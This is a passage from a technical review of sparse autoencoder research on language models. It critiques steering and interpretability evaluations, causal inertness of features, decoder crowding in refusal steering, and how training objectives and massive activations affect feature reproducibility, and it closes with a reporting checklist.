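The output score is still useful for choosing features. Removing features that scored below 0.01 discarded about 60% of them and increased the number of listed tokens in the steered text. That test is partly circular because it counts the same tokens that the output score uses. AxBench, which relies on a language-model judge, is more independent. The scores below are for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

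| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement described in the abstract of *SAEs Are Good for Steering* is relative to the AxBench figures. Filtering multiplied the team's own unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The score also depends on the cut-off, and the three lower ones they tried gave only 0.33 to 0.37 at layer 20. The filtered SAE scores higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because filtering drops every concept whose feature fails the test, while the ReFT-r1 and prompting scores cover all the concepts.

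### Interpretability and steering

Wang and colleagues compared 90 whole SAEs, so quadrants based on their data would sort SAEs rather than features. If two measurements have a bell-shaped joint distribution, splitting each at its median puts (1 + τ)/4 of the data points in the group that is high on both, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. With τ at about 0.30, about 29 of the 90 SAEs would be above the median on both interpretability and steering, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. About 16 would be above the median on interpretability but below it on steering, and another 16 the reverse. Choosing an SAE for its interpretability would therefore help somewhat with steering, but would often select one that steers poorly.

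The two scores were most strongly correlated in sparse SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at an L0 of 50, 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. Averaged over SAEs with matched L0, the correlation was only 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so some of the overall correlation may exist because L0 affects both scores. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 for SAEs trained with the BatchTopK, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU objectives, but was −0.20 for Gated SAEs. The Gated result is weak evidence of a real reversal, because with only 18 SAEs per objective, unrelated scores would often give a correlation between −0.34 and 0.34.

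Wang and colleagues also looked for features that steer well, using the change in the model's confidence when they amplify a feature. They define confidence over the k most likely next tokens:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

They rank features by the absolute change in C_k. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected by output score. On Gemma 2 9B, the advantage over output score was smaller (0.289 versus 0.255). These gains may be overstated, because they tried several tiers of features on the steering task and kept the best tier for each SAE.

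They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection, based on a correlation of −0.07. But this correlation is between an SAE's interpretability and the *percentage improvement* in its steering score from selecting features, not its score after selection. Suppose selection doubles one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. Both improve by 100%, so the improvement is unrelated to interpretability, but the second SAE is still twice as good at steering. If it is also the more interpretable one, the original relationship still holds after selection. The result shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection.

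### Alignment and causal effect

Bal's toy study measures whether a feature points in the right direction and whether it has any effect. A small network compressed 32 underlying features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the network's activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13, and matched each of the 22 features to the SAE feature with the largest absolute cosine similarity. A match was aligned if that similarity was at least 0.90. It was causally inert if the SAE feature activated on none of 500 inputs containing only the underlying feature, because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

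In the poor SAE, 17 of all 22 matched pairs (77%) were inert. The abstract instead reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar were inert, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In the study's initial experiments, only about 11% of the 22 features, or two or three, passed the bar in SAEs with k = 13. Most of the 17 were therefore probably low on both measurements, and a lack of causal effect is unsurprising in such features.

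A later run, which made training deterministic, counted only the matches above the bar:

| SAE | Aligned | Aligned but inert |
|---|---|---|
| Good (k = 4) | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Poor (k = 13) | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

Even these counts depend on small details. One match in the poor SAE had a cosine of 0.924 and was also close to the TopK cut-off. Tiny rounding differences changed the result from 3 inert out of 18 on Linux to 4 out of 19 on Windows.

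The inert matches in the table have cosines of at least 0.986, so a stricter cosine threshold wouldn't remove them all. They come from pairs of underlying features that point in opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 of the toy network have a cosine of −0.9998. SAE feature 78 activates whenever feature 1 is present, but it can't take negative values, so it never activates for feature 8. Because Bal matches by *absolute* cosine, feature 78 is also the best match for feature 8, at 0.9997. With signed cosines, the match between features 78 and 8 would move from "aligned but inert" to "not aligned".

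Bal concludes that better training can't remove this kind of inertness, but a rough calculation suggests that the good SAE represents feature 8 elsewhere. Each underlying feature is present in 5% of inputs, with a size spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average squared size when present is ⅓. If its direction has a length of about 1, leaving it out entirely would add about 0.017 (0.05 × ⅓) to the average squared error. The k = 4 SAEs in the initial experiments had a *total* error of about 0.011, so other SAE features must have reconstructed most of the missing half of each pair. Matching by signed cosine might find them.

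An inert match can still be useful for steering. When Bal forced SAE feature 78 to a negative value, the toy network's output for feature 8 changed 310 times as much as its average output for the other features. Yet monitoring feature 78's activation would never detect feature 8. An evaluator should test monitoring and steering separately, using activations for the first and interventions for the second, because passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

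Bal found that one of seven features in GPT-2 Small was inert. This 14% rate is too uncertain to apply to real models in general, since its 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 58%. The sample was small because few concepts had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5.

### Decoder crowding and steering strength

If we could tell from an SAE's weights how strongly to steer each feature, we would avoid a lot of trial and error. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on refusals in *Look Before You Steer*. They measured how crowded a feature is by averaging the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. They then steered with strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

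Crowded features generally needed less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and the strength needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. If the relationship is roughly bell-shaped, splitting both measures at their medians would put about 69% of the more crowded features in the half that needs less steering for the 9B model and 60% for the 2B model, compared with 50% by chance. Crowding can therefore help decide which features to try first, but it can't replace testing different strengths. A regression on the geometry and co-activation measures explained almost none of the variation in the strength needed.

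The proposed explanation is that steering one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. If a neighbour has a cosine of 0.4, ten units of steering add four units along the neighbour's direction. This helps only if the neighbours also promote refusal. The data are consistent with this: the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. So what the neighbours represent may matter more than how many there are. Khan and colleagues chose features that activate more on harmful prompts and then, in most cases, discarded those with little effect on the output, so crowding might not help in the rest of the dictionary.

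At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was −0.51 without the features that never reached the threshold, but only −0.22 with them. More features fail when the threshold is higher. For a 2B SAE with 65,000 features, 3% failed to produce a rise of five percentage points and 30% failed to produce a rise of 20. The keyword test also missed 42% of refusals, so some features that seemed to fail may have worked.

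The ordering disappeared on Qwen3-8B, where the correlation between crowding and strength was about 0.01 among the 98 features that reached the threshold. Including the 15 that did not reach it raised the correlation to +0.28, because those features tended to be crowded. Khan and colleagues describe this as crowding still predicting whether a feature can be steered at all. But the direction is the opposite of Gemma's, so anyone who used the Gemma rule on Qwen would start with the wrong features.

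They suggest two causes, both of which could make crowding too uniform across features to rank them well. The Qwen SAE was a BatchTopK SAE, and they argue that competition across a batch lets features stay active without well-separated directions. Its training data also left out attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention and have unusually large activations.

BatchTopK can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama 3.1 8B SAEs also used it and still showed a weak ordering, with correlations of about −0.2 at both layers tested. The Gemma SAEs, which used JumpReLU, differ from the Qwen SAEs in training objective, language model, data filtering, relative layer depth and dictionary width. No comparison in the study isolates any of these factors.

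### Replacing one effect score with many

All these tables reduce a feature's causal effect to one number, which may hide important variation between contexts. Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), the method that Hoang and Chatterjee introduced, describes the variation instead:

1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
2. In each, run the model with the SAE's reconstruction, then again with the feature removed. The difference in output scores is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary.
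3. Scale every difference vector to length 1 and calculate the cosine similarity between each pair.
4. Assign the first pattern that fits. The options are a single direction, two opposite directions, several separate directions, a low-dimensional space, or an average direction with low-dimensional variation around it.

Features with fewer than eight usable contexts get no label. Of the rest, those that fit none of the patterns get a weaker description, such as "diffuse", or count as undefined.

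Suppose removing a feature changes the output in direction (1, 0) in ten contexts and (−1, 0) in ten others. The average effect is zero, and the average similarity between pairs is about −0.05, so a single score would make the feature look as if it has no consistent effect. FEGA would detect that all 20 effects lie on one line. The feature may be useful for steering if the user can tell which sign applies.

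Hoang and Chatterjee applied the method to features involved in recalling which country a city is in, using three SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B:

| Objective | Features with enough contexts | Single direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) |

Single directions were rare under every objective, which should worry anyone who steers by adding a fixed vector. The larger differences between objectives are harder to interpret. TopK had the highest share of low-dimensional effects, but ReLU had the largest number of them. The procedure for finding relevant features selected 12,900 from the ReLU SAE and only 2,828 from the TopK one, so the ReLU group may contain many more features that play only a marginal role.

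The method was most informative for features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing nine such features from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while accuracy averaged 94% after removing nine similarly active features. But across tasks of this kind, 74 of the 80 features that received a label had diffuse effects, which makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different tokens. A quadrant table that used consistency as its causal measurement would put these features in the low group, even when a task depends on them.

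### Changing the strength and the combination

A feature's group can also depend on how strongly the evaluator steers and what else they steer with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose testing a grid of conditions that varies both the steering strength and what is steered. The evaluator can steer the feature alone, the feature with several others, or a random direction that changes the activation by the same amount. Researchers usually test a feature alone at one typical strength, which covers only one cell of the grid.

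One Gemma 2 2B feature seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI, judging from the text that activated it most. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Steering with the feature at a strength of −200 reduced this to 61%, as expected from the label. But it also raised the share of answers written in the first person plural ("we") from 6% to 100%, and the text was still coherent. The label describes the contexts in which the feature normally activates, but it omits part of the effect of steering with it. Such clear changes in coherent text may be uncommon. A screen of 50 features on Qwen3-1.7B found no others, although steered text there often became too repetitive to judge.

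The Qwen experiments also suggest that some features matter more together. Suppressing any one of three features at a strength of 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three at that strength produced text with meaningless codes in place of content in 7 of 72 completions. The codes appeared in only 6 of 2,400 completions with random directions of matching size, and in none of 360 with five other sets of three features. However, suppressing all three is almost twice as large an intervention as suppressing one. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed one of the features at a strength of 1,000 to compensate, 1 of 90 completions had the codes. That rate is lower than with all three, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the evidence that the combination matters is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

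Adding up the effects of removing individual features often predicts the effect of removing several together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed subsets of the 16 most active features on each prompt and predicted the results by adding the features' individual effects. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects on held-out subsets was 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of features raised it to 0.996. Steering with several features was less predictable. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, individual effects gave a correlation of 0.59, and pair terms raised it to 0.78. An evaluator who plans to steer with a combination of features should therefore test that combination directly, even if each feature falls in the best quadrant on its own.

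## Testing whether a finding comes from the model or from the objective

Many findings about SAE features come from a single kind of SAE. A pattern in those features may belong to the language model, or the training objective may produce it in almost any model. Retraining under a second objective helps to separate the two, provided little else changes:

1. Collect one set of activations and train every SAE on it, in the same order and with the same preprocessing.
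2. Choose at least two objectives. Keep the width fixed and tune every SAE to the same L0.
3. Train several seeds under each objective.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on every SAE, and compare the gap between objectives with the spread between seeds.

Published comparisons rarely meet all these conditions. The study of decoder crowding, for instance, changed the language model along with the objective.

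Changing the training activations or L0 can change the results even when the objective stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on randomly chosen activations with SAEs trained on equally many activations chosen to be far apart. The SAEs trained on far-apart activations scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons, but generally reconstructed less well. In the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, raising L0 from 32 to 64 increased the share of unstable features from 5.3% to 9.8%. Changing the objective had an effect of similar size. Among SAEs that explained about 88% of the variance, 8.0% of TopK features were unstable, compared with 3.4% of JumpReLU features.

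### Reading the result

A finding that persists when the objective changes is more likely to come from the model, but two objectives can share a bias. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which arrangements of concepts each encoder can isolate. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. Whether a TopK feature is active depends on the other features, which allows more complicated boundaries, but every input gets the same number of active features, even if one concept needs a single direction and another needs a plane. Agreement between ReLU and JumpReLU is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and TopK.

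*WriteSAE* (2026) reports a finding that held under both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Its SAEs decompose the recurrent state of a small Qwen model, a memory that the model updates at each token. Under both objectives, some features pointed in directions similar to the model's own updates ("registers") and others didn't ("bundles"). The typical register was 29 times as similar to the model's updates as the typical bundle in one SAE and 105 times as similar in the other. The SAEs also differed in sparsity. L0 was 32 for BatchTopK and about 1,142 for JumpReLU, which is more than half of the 2,048 features, so the JumpReLU SAE was hardly sparse. An evaluator could reasonably report that the two groups exist, but not how much they differ.

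A finding that changes from one SAE to another takes more work to explain, because SAEs from different sources differ in many ways. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that activate on only one word. Ablating such a feature usually lowered the model's score for that word. In SAEs from the public Llama Scope collection, however, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time, whereas features from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs were harder to replace. The activation function doesn't explain this difference, because changing only that reversed its direction. Cho and colleagues therefore consider the rest of the training recipe the likely cause, and they recommend treating the SAE family as an experimental variable.

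### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan came much closer to isolating a cause in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). They started from a property of language models that is independent of SAEs. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries of the activation vector can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these large values occur in two fixed entries, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They barely change with the input and act like a constant that the model adds.

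Massive activations appear only in intermediate layers. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the model's normalisation turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors, which lets them serve as attention sinks. They also dominate the variance. Suppose ordinary tokens have activations of length 1 in random directions, while one token in 100 has an activation of length 100 in a fixed direction. If p is the share of long tokens and c is their length, the fixed direction's share of the variance is

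pc² / (pc² + 1) = 100/101, or about 99%

That direction is then the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a more general version of this result, and its bounds are nearly exact in the layers where massive activations occur. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan tested, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

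### Splitting the reconstruction score

FVU weights every direction by its variance, so it splits into two parts:

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

Here w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, and "content" is Delisle and Tan's name for everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and total FVU is about (1 − w₁) times content FVU.

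For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and content FVU is 0.330. Since 0.00112 × 0.330 = 0.00037, the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the content variance unexplained. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain 99.89%, so the other features change the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The same split can be applied to any public SAE, but the result depends on which tokens the evaluator includes and how they scale the activations. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report very different scores for the same SAE. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU is 1.03 times total FVU after OpenAI's training normalisation, but 10.9 times in the original activations. For Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio is 2.1. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, has a median ratio of 98.8 over all tokens. Its developers left out activations with extreme norms during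 training. When Delisle and Tan did the same in evaluation, which removed about 0.8% of tokens in the early and middle layers, the ratio in those layers fell to about 1.03.

### The most important features recur least

Delisle and Tan tested the expectation that the features that matter most to the model return most reliably in a second run. They used TopK SAEs (k = 64) at the middle layer of each model and measured a feature's importance by how much the next-token loss rose when they set the feature to zero in the reconstruction. They then compared the sharing rate of the 50 most important features with that of the whole dictionary. A feature counted as shared if its best match in the other run, by decoder direction, met a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

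On GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 46.6% of the whole dictionary. On Qwen the figures were 6.0% and 47.8%. The top 50 had matches less often than the whole dictionary in seven of the ten models. On Gemma 2 2B they had matches more often, at 87% versus 58%.

This reversal affects only the top of the ranking. Among the top 300 features, GPT-2's sharing rate was 60%, and across whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated in every model. The result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features account for most of a dictionary's effect. The reversal still matters in practice because researchers usually study the top-ranked features, for example when they trace which features produce a behaviour.

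Most of the irreproducible features at the top help reconstruct PC1. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine between the two directions. Features with almost no alignment recurred at the normal rate. A few dictionaries had a feature with alignment above 0.6, and it recurred in every run. Between these extremes, each SAE had 38 to 106 partly aligned features, which they call tiles, and at most 2.6% of them recurred.

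### Why the TopK loss doesn't settle on one answer

Suppose an activation is (1, 0, 0), with PC1 as the first axis. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly in at least three ways:

| Active features | Activations | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 0.71 each | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0.71 each | 0 | 1.41 |

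In the second and third rows, each feature is at 45 degrees to PC1, and the parts perpendicular to PC1 cancel. The TopK loss is zero in all three cases, as long as k is at least 2, so it does not favour the single feature. One seed may learn the second solution and another the third. No feature in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so the sharing rate is zero. An L1 penalty is lower for the first solution, so adding it favours the single feature. Delisle and Tan prove that, for an exact reconstruction with decoder directions of length 1, the sum of feature activations is smallest when every active feature points in the same direction as the model activation being reconstructed.

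Cancellation also explains why these features look so important. Suppose the two features are at 80 degrees to PC1, which gives an alignment of 0.03, well within the range of the real tiles. Each now needs an activation of 2.88. Removing one leaves (0.5, −2.84, 0), which has a large component in a direction where the original activation had none. Removing both leaves (0, 0, 0), which is closer to the original activation.

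The real SAEs behave much like this. For the top 50 features on GPT-2, removing only the part of each feature's contribution that lies outside PC1 caused 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole contribution. The share was lower on some other models, down to 71% on Llama 3.1 8B, so disrupted cancellation isn't the only source of damage.

The reversal therefore depends on both the objective and how an evaluator measures importance. Zeroing a feature breaks the cancellation completely. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive activation with another positive value from the same feature, the sharing rate of GPT-2's top 50 rose to 83%, with no change to the SAEs. On Pythia-1.4B, the rate was only 27.5% with the same replacement. Leaving the first token of each text out of the GPT-2 ranking raised the rate from 5.5% to 70%, because GPT-2's massive activations mostly occur on that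 token.

### Changing one term in the loss

If the missing penalty is what allows the tiles, adding it should make the top features recur. Delisle and Tan added β times the sum of activations to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and trained five seeds at each of four strengths, with the same batches in the same order:

| β | Top 50 shared | Whole dictionary shared | L0 | Content FVU | Partly aligned features per SAE | Partly aligned features shared |
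|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 0.1394 | 65 | 3% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 0.1389 | 97 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 0.1387 | 461 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 0.1387 | 1,307 | 72% |

The sharing rate of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and content FVU each changed by less than 1%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between TopK and L1 SAEs, which would normally differ in reconstruction too. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so GPT-2 alone can't explain the low rate at β = 0.

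More data might not have had the same effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAEs trained on more and more data converge to the same features, but only if the loss has a single best dictionary (ignoring the order of its features). For PC1, many dictionaries tie for the lowest TopK loss, so the result doesn't apply there. A larger dataset could still change the sharing rate of the rest of the dictionary, since Delisle and Tan trained on only five million tokens, for about 16 passes.

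### Five objectives on eight models

The next comparison changed the whole objective. These are the sharing rates of the top 50 features:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 6% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
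| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 99% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 15% | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9% | 10% | 15% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 81% | 73% | 76% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

L1 was the only objective under which the top features recurred reliably in every model. It also had the highest sharing rate over whole dictionaries, at 69–85% compared with 46–66% for TopK. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding.

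The SAEs in this table had only roughly matched L0. The L1 SAEs had from 49 active features on GPT-2 to 74 on Gemma 2 2B, while the TopK SAEs had about 64. Delisle and Tan therefore repeated the comparison for TopK, BatchTopK and L1, using L1 SAEs with 58 to 63 active features. The L1 rates were again 95–99%, and the TopK rate on GPT-2 was 5.8%, so the difference in L0 doesn't explain the gap between L1 and TopK.

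The Gated column is less reliable. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 raised the sharing rate from 15% to 77%, while L0 fell from about 70 to 58, so a single number for Gated SAEs on that model means little. A more controlled experiment on GPT-2 may explain why the results are so erratic. Adding a penalty (β = 0.1) on the parameters that set only the magnitudes, which the ordinary Gated loss does not penalize, raised the sharing rate from 11% to 89%. Applying the same penalty only through the encoder weights that gates and magnitudes share left the rate at 10%. The JumpReLU column should also be read with caution, because these SAEs set their thresholds on a schedule, whereas the usual version learns them.

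The two Gemma models are the exception, since their top 50 features recurred more often than the dictionary as a whole under all five objectives. An evaluator who tested only Gemma 2 2B, as much SAE research does, would conclude that important features are reproducible and that the objective hardly matters, while one who tested only TopK on GPT-2 would conclude the opposite. The sharing rate is low only when PC1 is dominant and the loss allows many ways of reconstructing it.

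Models differ in many ways besides PC1, so comparing layers within one model is a useful check. At the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93% of the variance and TopK's top 50 had a sharing rate of 8%. At the final layer, where PC1 held only 11%, the sharing rate was 96%.

### Agreement between runs doesn't prove the features are right

The penalty mostly made different seeds learn the same partly aligned features. The last two columns of the penalty table don't fit the simpler explanation that it replaced each group of tiles with one feature along PC1, which should have made partly aligned features rarer. Instead, they increased from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, over 40% of a dictionary of 3,072. They still made up 73% of the top 50, and the number of strongly aligned features rose only from about 2 to 10.

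One possible reason is that the L1 penalty favors merging PC1 into the content features. Subtracting the average activation still leaves ordinary tokens with a component along PC1. Giving that component its own feature adds to the penalty, so the total penalty may be lower if each content feature includes a little of PC1 instead. If so, SAEs trained from different seeds agree partly because they all learn the same distortion.

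Features can recur reliably even when the SAE is poor. With a stronger penalty on Pythia-1.4B (β = 10), 98% of the top 50 features and 93% of the whole dictionary recurred, but L0 fell to about 8 and content FVU rose from 0.23 to 0.54. A penalty that works in one setup can also fail in another. In a second GPT-2 experiment, which also limited the size of each training update, β = 0.3 left only 53 features alive and a content FVU of 1.00. That SAE reconstructed nothing outside PC1, yet its total FVU was 0.046, which means it explained 95% of the total variance.

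*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering the true features, but agreement alone isn't enough. On data with known features, the more reproducible objective isn't always the more accurate one. In Bal's toy network, TopK recovered all 22 well-represented features in each of three seeds at an L0 of about 4, while L1 recovered 77% on average. The toy data had no massive activations, so this result doesn't justify preferring TopK on GPT-2, but it is a reason not to choose L1 for its sharing rate alone.

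### Bypassing the first component

Delisle and Tan's main remedy leaves the objective alone and takes PC1 out of the SAE's input:

1. Compute the average activation μ and the PC1 direction v₁ from the training data.
2. Subtract μ from each activation, then subtract the part that lies along v₁.
3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. Add the PC1 part and μ back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model.

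The last step is essential, because the model relies on PC1. Removing PC1 from Qwen's activations raised its next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

In the models with massive activations where the top features had recurred poorly, bypass raised those features' sharing rate from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. Content FVU also fell, by 34% on Qwen and by 1–5% on the other models. Part of the gain comes from features no longer having to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were at least slightly aligned with PC1. On Qwen, 27 of the 64 were aligned with it even on ordinary tokens. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but reducing k to 63 to compensate kept 99% of the improvement on Qwen and 68–80% on the three other models tested.

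A fix for an existing SAE that needs no retraining is to drop from the importance ranking every feature with an alignment of 0.01 or more. This excluded at most 4% of live features and gave top-50 sharing rates of 77.5–96%.

Testing how features affect the model's behaviour is a more independent check on these rankings than agreement between seeds. Delisle and Tan picked five features from each top 50 and edited them to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if the verb both changed when the edit came from a sentence with a different subject and stayed the same when only another noun differed. With the original ranking, the edits never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the filtered ranking, they succeeded 9%, 32% and 4% of the time. Bypass gave similar rates, and on Gemma 2 2B all the rankings gave about 65%. The corrected rankings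 are clearly better on the affected models, although most edits still failed.

Bypass has several limits:

- It makes the top of the ranking more reproducible, but not the dictionary as a whole. On GPT-2, the sharing rate over all features was 47% before and 44% after.
- It helps only where one direction dominates. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the top-50 rate went from 96% to 92%.
- Descriptions of the top features predicted activations better on GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but worse on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Average probing accuracy with 20 features changed by less than a percentage point on every model.
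- On DINOv2, a vision model, bypass lowered the sharing rate over the whole dictionary from 29% to 17%, and improved content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333.
- The SAE no longer says anything about PC1, so someone who wants to understand attention sinks has to study that direction separately.

Other kinds of preprocessing have different drawbacks. Whitening rescales the activations towards equal variance in every direction. On Qwen, it reduced content FVU by 39%, slightly more than bypass in the same test, but raised total FVU to 2.4 times its original value. SAEs trained without the extreme tokens failed badly on those tokens. On GPT-2, their total FVU over all tokens was 3.5, which is worse than replacing every activation with the average.

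### A checklist for reporting

A report that a finding depends on the training objective should include:

1. **The scope of the claim.** Name the model, layer, objective, width and L0. "Important features rarely recur in TopK SAEs at the middle layer of GPT-2" is a claim that others can check.
2. **The data and preprocessing.** Give the number of distinct tokens and passes over them, how the activations were selected, and any centring, rescaling or filtering. Include encoder details that seem minor, since *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) found that apparently incidental choices of architecture affect how separable features are.
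3. **The measured L0 of every SAE.** A target isn't enough. If the SAEs can't be matched exactly, train some on either side of the target and check whether the finding changes.
4. **Reconstruction with and without PC1.** Report PC1's share of the variance, both FVU scores, and which tokens they cover.
5. **Results for each seed.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds next to reconstruction loss. Give it separately for the features that the finding concerns. List failed runs too.
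6. **A second measure of importance.** If the finding relies on setting features to zero, repeat it with replacement values.
7. **An experiment that changes one term in the loss.** Report everything else that moved, including the number of live features and their alignment with PC1.
8. **A case where the proposed cause is absent.** This could be another layer of the same model.
9. **A test of correctness that doesn't rely on agreement.** Use synthetic data with known features, or an intervention with a predicted effect on the model's behaviour.
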